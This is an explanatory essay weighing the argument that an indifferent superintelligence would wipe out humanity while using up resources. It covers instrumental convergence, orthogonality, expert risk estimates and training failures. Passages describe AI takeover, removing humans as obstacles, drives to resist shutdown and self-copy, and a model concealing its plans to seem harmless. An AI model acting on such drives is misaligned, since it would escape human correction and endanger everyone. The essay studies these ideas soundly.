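# Would an Indifferent Superintelligence Destroy Humanity as a Byproduct? The Argument from Instrumental Convergence and Resource Use

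## The argument and its premises

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive task that matters for achieving goals in the world. Nobody has built one. According to one argument in the study of AI risk, the first superintelligence could kill every human without bearing anyone ill will. The AI would have some goal in which people play no part, and matter and energy would be useful for that goal, as they are for almost any other. Human bodies are made of matter, and human lives depend on air, water, farmland and sunlight. An AI that put all of these to other uses would destroy humanity as a byproduct.

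*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006) contains the best-known statement of the argument: the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The 2006 text was a draft, published as a chapter of the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). In the chapter, the sentence follows a scenario in which an AI has obtained molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things out of individual atoms, and can rearrange the matter of the solar system with nobody able to stop it. People who quote the sentence alone leave out this condition, on which much of the argument depends.

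The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a fuller version in chapter 8 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Its goals could easily be nothing like human ones, and it would probably have reason to gather resources without limit. He adds that human beings "consist of useful resources (such as conveniently located atoms)" and depend on many more resources nearby. Bostrom concludes that human extinction could easily follow. Some later writers say that it almost certainly would, which needs stronger premises.

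### Goals, means and indifference

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An agent can be very skilled at these whatever it is trying to do. This idea underlies the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps achieve a final goal.

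If a woman wants to be at her sister's wedding, being there is her final goal, while getting fuel and cash for the trip are instrumental goals. A man driving to a football match would want fuel and cash too. A utility function ranks possible outcomes by giving each a number, such as 10 for arriving on time, 6 for arriving late and 0 for missing the wedding. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If driving gives her a 90 percent chance of being on time and a 10 percent chance of being late, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. If the train gives her a 70 percent chance of being on time and a 30 percent chance of missing the wedding because of a cancellation, its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. An expected utility maximizer picks the option with the highest expected utility, which here is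 driving.

Her windscreen kills two hundred insects on the way. She has nothing against insects, but they have no entry in her ranking, so no number of dead ones could change her choice. This is strict indifference, a weight of exactly zero. Now suppose that each dead insect lowers the score for driving by 0.001. Two hundred of them lower it by 0.2, to 9.4, and she still drives. But if a second road were equally quick and had fewer insects, she would now have a reason to take it. Small concern, a positive weight that is tiny beside the agent's other aims, saves the insects only when saving them means giving up very little. Whether a superintelligence would have to give up more than that to spare humanity is one of the main disputes among people who otherwise agree about the danger.

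In this literature, saying that an AI "wants" something does not imply that it has feelings. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to the institute's views, counts a system as goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term outcome. The chess program Stockfish is goal-oriented within chess because, whatever its opponent does, it finds a new way of trying to win.

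### The six premises

1. The first superintelligence can reshape the material world unopposed.
2. Its final goals give humans no weight.
3. More resources serve almost any final goal.
4. Its demand for resources does not stop short of Earth.
5. Using those resources destroys human bodies or what they need to live.
6. Nothing else gives it reason to spare humans.

These premises imply that the first superintelligence destroys humanity as a byproduct. Extra matter and energy would very probably serve the AI's goal, whatever it turns out to be (premise 3), and the amount the AI can use includes what is on Earth (premise 4). The AI therefore has a reason to take Earth's resources. Nobody can prevent it from doing so (premise 1), and taking them would kill people (premise 5). An agent with both a reason and the power to do something holds back only if it also has a reason not to do it. That reason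 would have to come either from what the AI wants for its own sake, which premise 2 rules out, or from some use it has for living humans, which premise 6 rules out.

The deduction relies on premise 4, and premise 3 is the evidence for that premise. The argument needs the general claim about "almost any" goal because nobody knows what goal a system that does not exist would have, or whether that goal would call for all the matter within reach. The deduction also needs an assumption missing from the list, that the AI acts on its goals consistently, roughly as an expected utility maximizer would. The argument does not apply to a system that is brilliant at individual tasks but pursues nothing in particular between them.

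The consequences differ depending on which premise is false. If humans or rival AIs can resist, contrary to premise 1, the AI has to fight, bargain or wait. A war with it might kill a great many people, but their deaths would result from conflict rather than being a byproduct of its resource use. If the AI gives humans some weight, contrary to premise 2, the outcome depends on whether that weight is positive or negative and how large it is. A negative weight makes the AI an enemy, and a tiny positive one may or may not be enough to save anybody. If premise 3 is false, the AI could still destroy humanity, but the argument would no longer be grounds for predicting it. An AI that happened to want all of Earth's matter would be just as lethal, but nobody could infer that it wanted this merely from its being intelligent and having goals.

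Premise 4 is false if the AI's goal is satiable, meaning that limited resources can fully meet it, or if the AI gets what it needs elsewhere in the solar system. Humans could then survive alongside it. Premise 5 is false if the AI's industry leaves the planet habitable. Humans could survive in that case too, though quite possibly with no say in what happens next. Premise 6 is false if humans are useful to the AI, in which case they survive for as long as they remain useful.

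Published versions divide the argument differently. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, replaces premise 1 with a "superpower" thesis that the AI has the means to bring any resource on Earth, humans included, under its control. Bostrom's passage about atoms combines premises 3 and 4 into one claim about open-ended resource acquisition and leaves premise 6 unstated. Separating the six premises makes it easier to see where two people disagree and how much must be true for the argument to succeed. If each premise had a probability of 80 percent given the ones before it, the probability that all six hold would be about 26 percent. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. To reach 90 percent by this argument alone, each of these probabilities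 would need to be just over 98 percent. MIRI does not rely on this argument alone, since it also expects an AI to get rid of humans as rivals.

### How the argument came together

The parts of the argument appeared in the literature one or two at a time. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to raise its own intelligence would use each gain to find the next one, and would soon be far ahead of any human. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that he called this the "intelligence explosion". The idea bears on premise 1 because it gives a reason why one machine might surpass everybody else. Bostrom added the indifferent goal in a 2003 essay on the ethics of advanced AI, which describes a superintelligence that exists to make paperclips and turns the Earth into paperclip factories. Yudkowsky's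 sentence about atoms followed in 2006.

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro generalized the point about resources. He argued that all advanced AI systems would probably show "basic drives", tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom adopted the underlying idea in a 2012 paper but objected to the word "drive", remarking that a typical person has no such drive to fill out a tax return, although doing so serves many of that person's goals. He called the idea instrumental convergence and presented it alongside the orthogonality thesis. In his 2014 book he added the point about the advantage of being first.

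Goertzel (2015), an AI developer who knew both Bostrom and Yudkowsky, found in his long review *Superintelligence* that nearly all the core ideas of Bostrom's book had appeared in Yudkowsky's writing earlier or at the same time. His more serious complaint was that both men argue that a terrible outcome is possible, then talk informally as though they had shown it to be likely. This seems a little unfair to Bostrom's passage about atoms, since Bostrom wrote "could", but it is reasonable to ask anyone who attaches a high probability to the conclusion whether they have shown that it is likely or only that it is possible.

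In an exchange that the economist Bryan Caplan published on his blog (Caplan, 2016), Yudkowsky listed the argument's premises and asked Caplan which ones he denied. Under instrumental convergence, Yudkowsky wrote that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost, which is the paperclips your atoms could have become. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the first premise too full of jargon to judge.

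The most prominent recent statement of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MIRI, where Soares is president, had published a shorter case, *The problem*, in February 2025. Soares summarized the book's argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking by saying that if powerful AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". The online supplement to the book's fifth chapter, *Its Favorite Things*, answers a long list of hopes that an AI might keep humans around. It repeatedly argues that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, which defends premise 6, and that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount, which defends premise 2 in its strict form.

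A reviewer in Lawfare judged the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. These doubts mostly concern premises 1 and 2. A reader who accepts both premises could still dispute the argument about resources.

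### Ways of dying, and outcomes short of death

An AI might kill people for any of three reasons, and the argument concerns only the first. First, people might die as a byproduct of something the AI does to achieve its goal, although their deaths themselves do nothing to advance that goal. MIRI compares this to the way builders treat the crabgrass on a construction site. Second, the AI might kill people because they are an obstacle, since they might switch it off or, as MIRI points out, build a second superintelligence with different goals. Third, a hostile AI might want people dead or suffering as an end in itself. The three cases differ in what would follow if everyone somehow survived without setting back the AI's project. An indifferent AI would have lost nothing, an AI trying to remove an obstacle would still face it and would try again, and a hostile AI would have failed to achieve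 its goal.

MIRI lists three kinds of behavior that would make a superintelligence lethal. Two are byproduct cases: extracting resources that people need, and spreading infrastructure whose waste and heat make the Earth uninhabitable. The third, competing for control, is the obstacle case, and the list does not include hostility.

The motives of preventing interference and acquiring resources would probably apply at different stages. While people can still interfere, an AI has a reason to stop them, even if it doesn't want their atoms. Once nobody can interfere, as premise 1 states, that reason largely disappears and the motive to acquire resources remains. An AI could also stop people from interfering without killing them. Taking away their weapons, computers and factories might be enough, in which case humanity would survive but lose control of its future.

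Writers on the subject should distinguish between several outcomes. Extinction means that no humans remain. Disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses control over its future, whether or not people die. An AI takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power from humans against their will, is one way this could happen. If eight billion people lived comfortably under an AI that they could never overrule, humanity would be disempowered but not extinct.

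"Existential catastrophe" is broader still. Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A superintelligence built on Earth is arguably Earth-originating intelligent life, so the death of every human would not obviously meet the first half of the definition. Whether it met the second half would depend on how much value the AI went on to create.

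People can hold very different views on AI takeover and human extinction. Soares argued that an AI would kill people in the post *But why would the AI kill us?* The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, with a chance closer to 50 percent than 99. That estimate is for billions of deaths, which is short of extinction. He also guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion.

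### The broader argument from power-seeking

Many people who worry about AI rely on a different argument, which requires only that AI disempower humanity. The standard version is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It has six steps, all about what happens by 2070, and Carlsmith gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones hold. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

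| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act as agents | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building aligned systems is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
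| The problem scales to the full disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called the numbers subjective and unstable, and thought he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit the steps exactly. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

The argument in Carlsmith's table works with many AI systems as well as with a single first one. It does not need premises 4 and 5, because it does not require that the systems' goals give humans a weight of exactly zero or that the systems use up the Earth. Somebody who rejected both premises could still accept every line of the table. It is harder to accept the byproduct argument while rejecting Carlsmith's, because an AI that kills everyone has also disempowered everyone. The probability that AI wipes out humanity as a byproduct therefore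 cannot be higher than the probability that AI permanently ends human control by any means over the same period.

Carlsmith's argument still needs a strong claim about what AI systems would do for power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that power could be useful for most goals without agents pursuing it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things. The point applies at least as strongly to the argument about resources, which requires an AI that goes as far as using up the human habitat. Defenders would answer that premise 2 is meant to address this objection, since Thorstad's scruples about robbing banks come from the weight he gives to other people. That is a reasonable answer,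 but it makes premise 2 very demanding, because nearly any scruple might count as an exception.

### What experts expect

The most often quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. In it, 1,321 of the researchers estimated the chance that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of the answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

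The wording combines extinction with disempowerment, so the answers don't show what respondents thought about extinction itself, let alone extinction as a byproduct. Who chose to respond may also have skewed the results. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take part. He declined because he thought many of the questions assumed the existential-risk point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high. Unfamiliarity with the arguments could instead make them too low. A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts had encountered few of the core concepts of AI safety.

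Estimates from other samples are very different. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent for a self-selected audience at a public event at Harvard, who answered a slightly altered version of the question beforehand. Kauk put the original question to 241 language models in November 2026 and got a median of 10 percent. In 88 percent of the answers, the most likely cause was loss of control over AI. He suspects that the models mostly repeat what people have written, including published surveys, so their agreement adds little evidence.

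The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has the newest expert figures, from a panel that answered between May 19 and June 10, 2026. It asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years, and did not ask about disempowerment. The median expert put this chance at 2 percent by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030. If progress is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, the median was 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. These figures include catastrophes far short of extinction, and they count deaths from a war fought with AI weapons as well as deaths caused by a superintelligence's use of resources.

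## What it means for an AI to be indifferent to humans

Premise 2 concerns how much weight the first superintelligence's final goals give to human survival. Suppose an AI scores an outcome by the share of all reachable resources that goes to its own project, and adds a bonus *w* if humanity survives. Taking everything, including the resources people need to survive, scores 1. If sparing people requires the AI to give up a share *c* of the resources, sparing them scores 1 − *c* + *w*. The AI therefore spares humanity if *w* is larger than *c* and destroys it if *w* is smaller.

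An AI with *w* = 0 is strictly indifferent. It takes the resources people live on, however small, because it values any gain in resources more than human survival. If sparing people required no resources at all, its goals would not favor either option. An AI with a weight of one billionth has a small concern for people, and spares humanity only if doing so takes less than a billionth of its resources. A hostile AI has a negative weight. At minus one billionth, it would use up to a billionth of everything within reach to kill people who were not in its way, which an indifferent AI would never do.

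Concern for something that only resembles human welfare is harder to classify. Suppose developers try to make an AI value satisfied people, but it ends up valuing anything that reports being satisfied. A living person runs on about 100 watts of food energy. If a chip that prints cheerful messages needs only one watt, the AI would rather run a hundred chips than sustain one person. Giving this value more weight would only strengthen the AI's preference for replacing people. The AI is indifferent to humans as such because it has no preference between a billion satisfied people and a billion cheerful chips that use the same amount of energy. People matter to it only as an inefficient way to produce reports of satisfaction, so premise 2 holds and their survival depends on premise 6.

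Yudkowsky and Soares use cases like this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, to argue that giving an AI some human values is different from giving it all of them at a low weight. One of their imagined AIs counts nearly all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Another wants to preserve humanity but edits it first, much as a conservationist might remove agonizing parasites from nature if that were possible. They offer these cases as illustrations rather than predictions. Several illustrate extinction poorly, though, because edited people living under strange rules have lost control of their future but are still alive.

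### Possible minds and likely minds

The usual support for premise 2 is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." For example, an AI's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as an intelligent agent that strongly wanted to become stupid and so might not stay intelligent. He adds in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal.

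The weak reading of the orthogonality thesis is that superintelligences with strange goals are possible. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a version of this, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. The strong reading is that such minds are likely, because knowing how intelligent an agent is tells you little about what it wants. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for arguing for the weak reading and then drawing conclusions from the strong one. Its author ran two small polls on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 respondents chose no relationship, or an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility.

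Premise 2 needs something close to the strong reading, because it is about the machine that somebody actually builds. Showing that an indifferent superintelligence is possible establishes only that the premise has a probability above zero. Even if only a tiny fraction of possible goals leaves room for humans, it does not follow that a superintelligence's goals would almost certainly fall outside that fraction, because AI developers do not pick goals at random and very few of them want to wipe out the world. Similarly, nearly all possible strings of a million letters are gibberish, but nearly every novel in a bookshop makes sense because novelists do not pick letters at random.

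Bostrom argued that indifference is likely because simple goals, such as counting sand, would be easier to build into an AI than humanlike values. This argument was more convincing in 2012, when people pictured programmers writing goals by hand, than it is for systems that learn from human text. Caplan also pressed Yudkowsky on the question of likelihood. Caplan replied that no species, including humans, is automatically nice, and that Yudkowsky's conclusion needed the premise that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". He found that premise plausible, but only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, and an AI designed as a weapon is a different danger from an indifferent one.

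### Moral insight and moral motivation

Many people expect a much smarter being to be a morally better one. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), discusses a version by the philosopher Peter Railton, who cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence that moral sensitivity and other abilities develop together. Dung also mentions an observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that very few of the great scientists of the 20th century supported the Nazis. (Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception.)

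The objection is that a superintelligence would find out what is right and that this knowledge would move it to act accordingly. David Hume held that skill at choosing means is compatible with any end, while Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, as *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) describes, hoped that the same capacity might lead to real moral insight. Bostrom argues that his thesis survives even if Hume was wrong, since an agent could have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs. He also borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. This man may be irrational, but he could still be superb at planning, which is all that Bostrom means by intelligence.

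Defenders of the thesis usually grant that a superintelligence would understand human values, but deny that this would make it care about them. A card sharp has to know what the other players want in order to take their money, but knowing this doesn't make him want them to win. Dung writes that a superintelligence might likewise be the best at writing ethics papers and have no interest in following their recommendations. Being able to reconsider its goals wouldn't make it want to change them either. If its goal were to make paperclips, adopting a nobler one would normally lead to fewer paperclips.

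Humans change their final goals on reflection, so a defender of the argument has to explain why a superintelligence would not. Dung suggests that an AI's final goals may be more like basic human drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. That comparison seems weak, since many people have fasted to death for a cause. He also suggests that AI systems get their goals from training, through a process separate from their reasoning, which may not be true of how people get theirs.

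### The charge of two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for AI risk equivocates on the word "intelligence". The case, as they reconstruct it, rests on the claims that a superintelligence would be beyond human control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both claims are true, but in different senses of the word. The claim about goals is true of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and consider what else matters.

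Müller and Cannon imagine an improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays Go. A normal Go program has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to think of things like "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off". Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think of that could not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go, and they find the line between the two thoughts arbitrary.

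Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that a Go-playing program can consider an idea from Müller and Cannon's list, that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, and still reject it. For an agent that cares only about winning at Go, utility consists of games won, so the statement is false. Häggström compares it with the statement that the moon is made of green cheese, which a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe. Reflecting on its goals would not lead an AI to human values either, because it would judge them by the goals it already has. An AI that wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead of making paperclips needs a standard for comparing the two, and its only standard is the number of paperclips.

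Häggström describes an exception in which a paperclip maximizer changes its own goal. A stronger AI that values ecosystems captures the maximizer and can read its source code. The stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts the ecosystem goal, and promises a permanent heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximizer calculates that obeying yields more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, conclude that a goal may be compatible with high intelligence in one environment and not in another. Neither the example nor this conclusion gives an AI without rivals a reason to become kind.

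Häggström's reply succeeds against the charge of equivocation. Reshaping the world unopposed takes planning, science and strategy, all of which serve a goal, so premise 1 and the orthogonality thesis can use the same instrumental notion of intelligence. Müller and Cannon consider a similar case, an AI with moral insight but no moral motivation. They object that its defenders would have to show that such an AI is possible, and would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis. Both points are right, but the byproduct argument can do without the thesis if it has premise 2. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Premise 2 doesn't require that either, since a superintelligence could lack human values even if intelligence and values go together in most minds.

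### If morality is objective

The Go program's conclusion about killing humans depends on "negative utility" having meaning only in terms of the program's own goal. If objective moral truths exist, the phrase might have another meaning, and Häggström admits that this could defeat his reasoning. *Against Coercion* (2026) says there is a "decent chance" that AI and humans would agree on values if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would then follow the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to.

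Häggström thinks this requires three things to be true. Objective moral truths must exist (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them (what he calls moral cognitivism), and knowing them must compel the agent to act on them (moral internalism). He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Dung cites, about 65 percent of the specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 percent towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, roughly 27 percent would hold both. The true figure is probably lower, because Dung expects realists to reject internalism more often than others do.

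Dung also doubts that internalism would help. An internalist can accept that a superintelligence might say killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turn everyone into paperclips. The internalist may say only that the machine's statement was not a sincere moral judgement. "This is not comforting," Dung writes. Someone who believes that a superintelligence must be capable of every kind of judgement humans make could still resist this conclusion, but that belief needs its own argument.

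Even the full Tall Order would not guarantee human survival. Häggström recalls a passage on hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, in Bostrom's 2014 book. If that view is correct, a perfectly moral AI has strong reasons to turn matter into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram per second, and human brains are far from the best design for that. It would treat people much as the AI with the cheerful chips does, but for moral reasons.

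The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer could not recognize a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that an AI that did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximizer. He later conceded that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of that kind. The answer also leaves open whether the systems developers actually build will have one.

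### What training might produce

Modern AI systems get their goals through training rather than from developers writing them in line by line. In reinforcement learning, a training process scores a system's behavior and adjusts the system toward higher scores. Dung counts this as evidence for orthogonality, since developers can train a system to do well on almost any reward function, including a pointless one such as the score in a video game. He leaves open whether an equally wide variety of reward functions could produce the full range of a superintelligence's abilities.

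In reward mis-specification, developers reward something that differs from what they want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines telling a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because somebody dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within hours it has read the medical literature and come up with millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumor so that it can test the compounds all at once, because trials on existing patients would be slow. Its instructions mentioned only a cure and speed, so it gives no weight to the suffering of its eight billion test subjects. This example illustrates indifference better than it illustrates the byproduct argument, since the AI needs its subjects alive for the trials. Russell concludes that people cannot specify objectives completely and correctly, and proposes machines that are uncertain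 about the true objective and therefore defer to humans.

Goal misgeneralization can occur even if the reward is exactly right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use the term for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. They placed an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key, and the agent earned a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, and an agent that pursued keys for their own sake would do about as well as one that pursued chests.

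The researchers then reversed the proportions, giving the agent six keys and three chests. Half the keys were useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to pick up the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Training had led it to value keys for their own sake. It still opened chests, so its goal included both but put too much emphasis on keys, which looks more like distorted concern than like a weight of zero on chests.

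More varied training can prevent such errors. In another of the group's experiments, agents trained on video game levels with a coin always at the right-hand end learned to run there, and mostly ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level could learn to find them anywhere in it. For a superintelligence, the most important situations missing from training would be those in which it really could take over the world, and nobody can safely include them.

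### Whether language models understand too well

The cancer AI and the key collector both seem to have misinterpreted what their designers wanted. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that systems which understand language would not make this mistake. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model and stores its beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary sentences. Researchers once tried to teach an older kind of agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red bricks over. They could have given a language agent the instruction in English, and it would have distinguished stacking a brick from flipping it. If a language agent were told that keys are for opening chests, it would collect only as many as it needed. Developers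 could also add rules such as "Do not harm humans".

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate how much this reduces the risk. They start from Carlsmith's estimates, which imply a roughly 10 percent chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, given that humanlike general AI exists. They lower that to 0.05 percent on one set of assumptions and 1.9 percent on a more modest set.

Thorstad agrees that the standard examples depend on very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and he got sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumors, he got a refusal and the explanation that its purpose was to save lives and prevent suffering.

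This is a good answer to the fear that an AI would follow an order literally and miss its meaning, but a weaker answer to premise 2. Defenders of that premise expect a superintelligence to know that people would object to the tumors, but doubt that it would care. A model that shared human values would have refused Thorstad's suggestion, but so would an indifferent model that had a reason to seem harmless. Thorstad himself notes that a system with such plans would hardly serve its goals by announcing them. Even if GPT-4o had no such motive, the conversation mostly tested its understanding. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) makes a similar mistake when it treats a model's grasp of ethics in the paperclip case as evidence against the orthogonality thesis, which allows a paperclip maximizer to understand ethics.

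Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a case that supports the distinction. OpenAI trained the language model InstructGPT to give helpful answers to harmless questions, but it also explained how to steal without getting caught. It had seemingly learned to be helpful whether or not the help did harm. A better understanding of theft would not have corrected this, because the problem was what training had disposed the model to do.

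They also consider whether a future language model might develop its own goals and hide them inside an innocent-looking plan for a Valentine's Day party. They answer that the model does not know its words are steering an agent and has nowhere to store a secret plan, since the agent's memory is readable text. That was reasonable for the agents of 2023, but developers have since trained language models specifically to work as agents, so it is much harder to assume that a model does not know it is steering one. Still, the training that teaches a model what people want also rewards it for acting accordingly, so its good behavior is some evidence about its motives. Tests of present systems can also look at what models do as well as what they say.

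### Underweighting and swamping

Thorstad's broader complaint is that the term "misaligned" covers harmless cases as well as dangerous ones. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no cause for concern. He describes two much more serious degrees of misalignment. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent assigns significantly less disvalue to some kinds of human disempowerment than it should. In rapid swamping, an agent values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of that goal outweighs the disvalue of disempowering humanity.

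Strict indifference is the extreme case of catastrophic underweighting, in which an AI assigns human extinction a disvalue of exactly zero. Rapid swamping doesn't require indifference. Suppose an AI values the loss of humanity at minus 1,000, which could be as much as a decent person would want, but values a galaxy full of paperclips at plus 1,000,000. If it must choose between humanity and the galaxy, it takes the galaxy. If it can have nearly the whole galaxy and spare people by giving up paperclips worth only 10, it spares them, because it comes out 990 ahead. An indifferent AI would take the last 10 at humanity's expense. An AI with rapid swamping could therefore be lethal in a conflict but harmless once it had won, which is close to the opposite of what the byproduct argument predicts.

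Thorstad accepts that mis-specified rewards and misgeneralized goals will occur and that some will go undetected. He denies that anyone has shown they would reach either of these degrees, and says that no existing example of goal misgeneralization comes close. This describes the existing examples fairly, but it is less reassuring about future systems, because no system has yet had the opportunity to disempower humanity.

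Read strictly, Premise 2 is true only if the AI gives humans no weight at all. Even a weight of a billionth would make it false. It is not obvious why a system that learned from an enormous amount of writing by and about people should end up at exactly zero. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that caring a little about every idea one meets is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and our tribal ancestry, and that an AI would not share it. Even if an AI did pick up a slight preference for "free people getting what they want", their "top guess" is that its millions of other preferences would distort that preference into something people would not enjoy.

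## Why different goals call for the same resources, and when the demand stops

An AI that does not care about people still needs a reason to take the resources they live on. Premise 3 is that more resources serve almost any final goal, and premise 4 is that the demand for resources does not stop before it includes Earth's. The case for premise 3 is fairly simple, but premise 4 is harder to assess because it depends on what kind of goal the AI has.

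### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's list

Omohundro (2008) introduced the basic drives in a paper that opens with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Unless its designers take special precautions, he argues, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. His later post *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains why a chess player would want resources. The robot's utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and lessons. That function doesn't penalize theft, so the robot has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

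Omohundro sorts the drives into four groups: self-protection, resources, efficiency and self-improvement. An AI would rather get resources early, because it can use them for longer and keep others from getting them first. It would also try to waste nothing. If an extra computer would win a chess-playing robot more games by studying openings than by studying endgames, the robot moves computers to openings until an extra one would help equally in either. Better algorithms are especially attractive, since the robot spends resources on them once and benefits for the rest of its existence.

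Bostrom defines instrumental convergence more carefully. Certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal for a wide range of final goals and situations, he writes, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He has five categories:

- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists can go on working toward its goal
- goal-content integrity, because an agent whose final goals change will stop working toward its present ones
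- cognitive enhancement, because better thinking usually leads to better decisions
- technological perfection, because better technology gets more out of the same inputs
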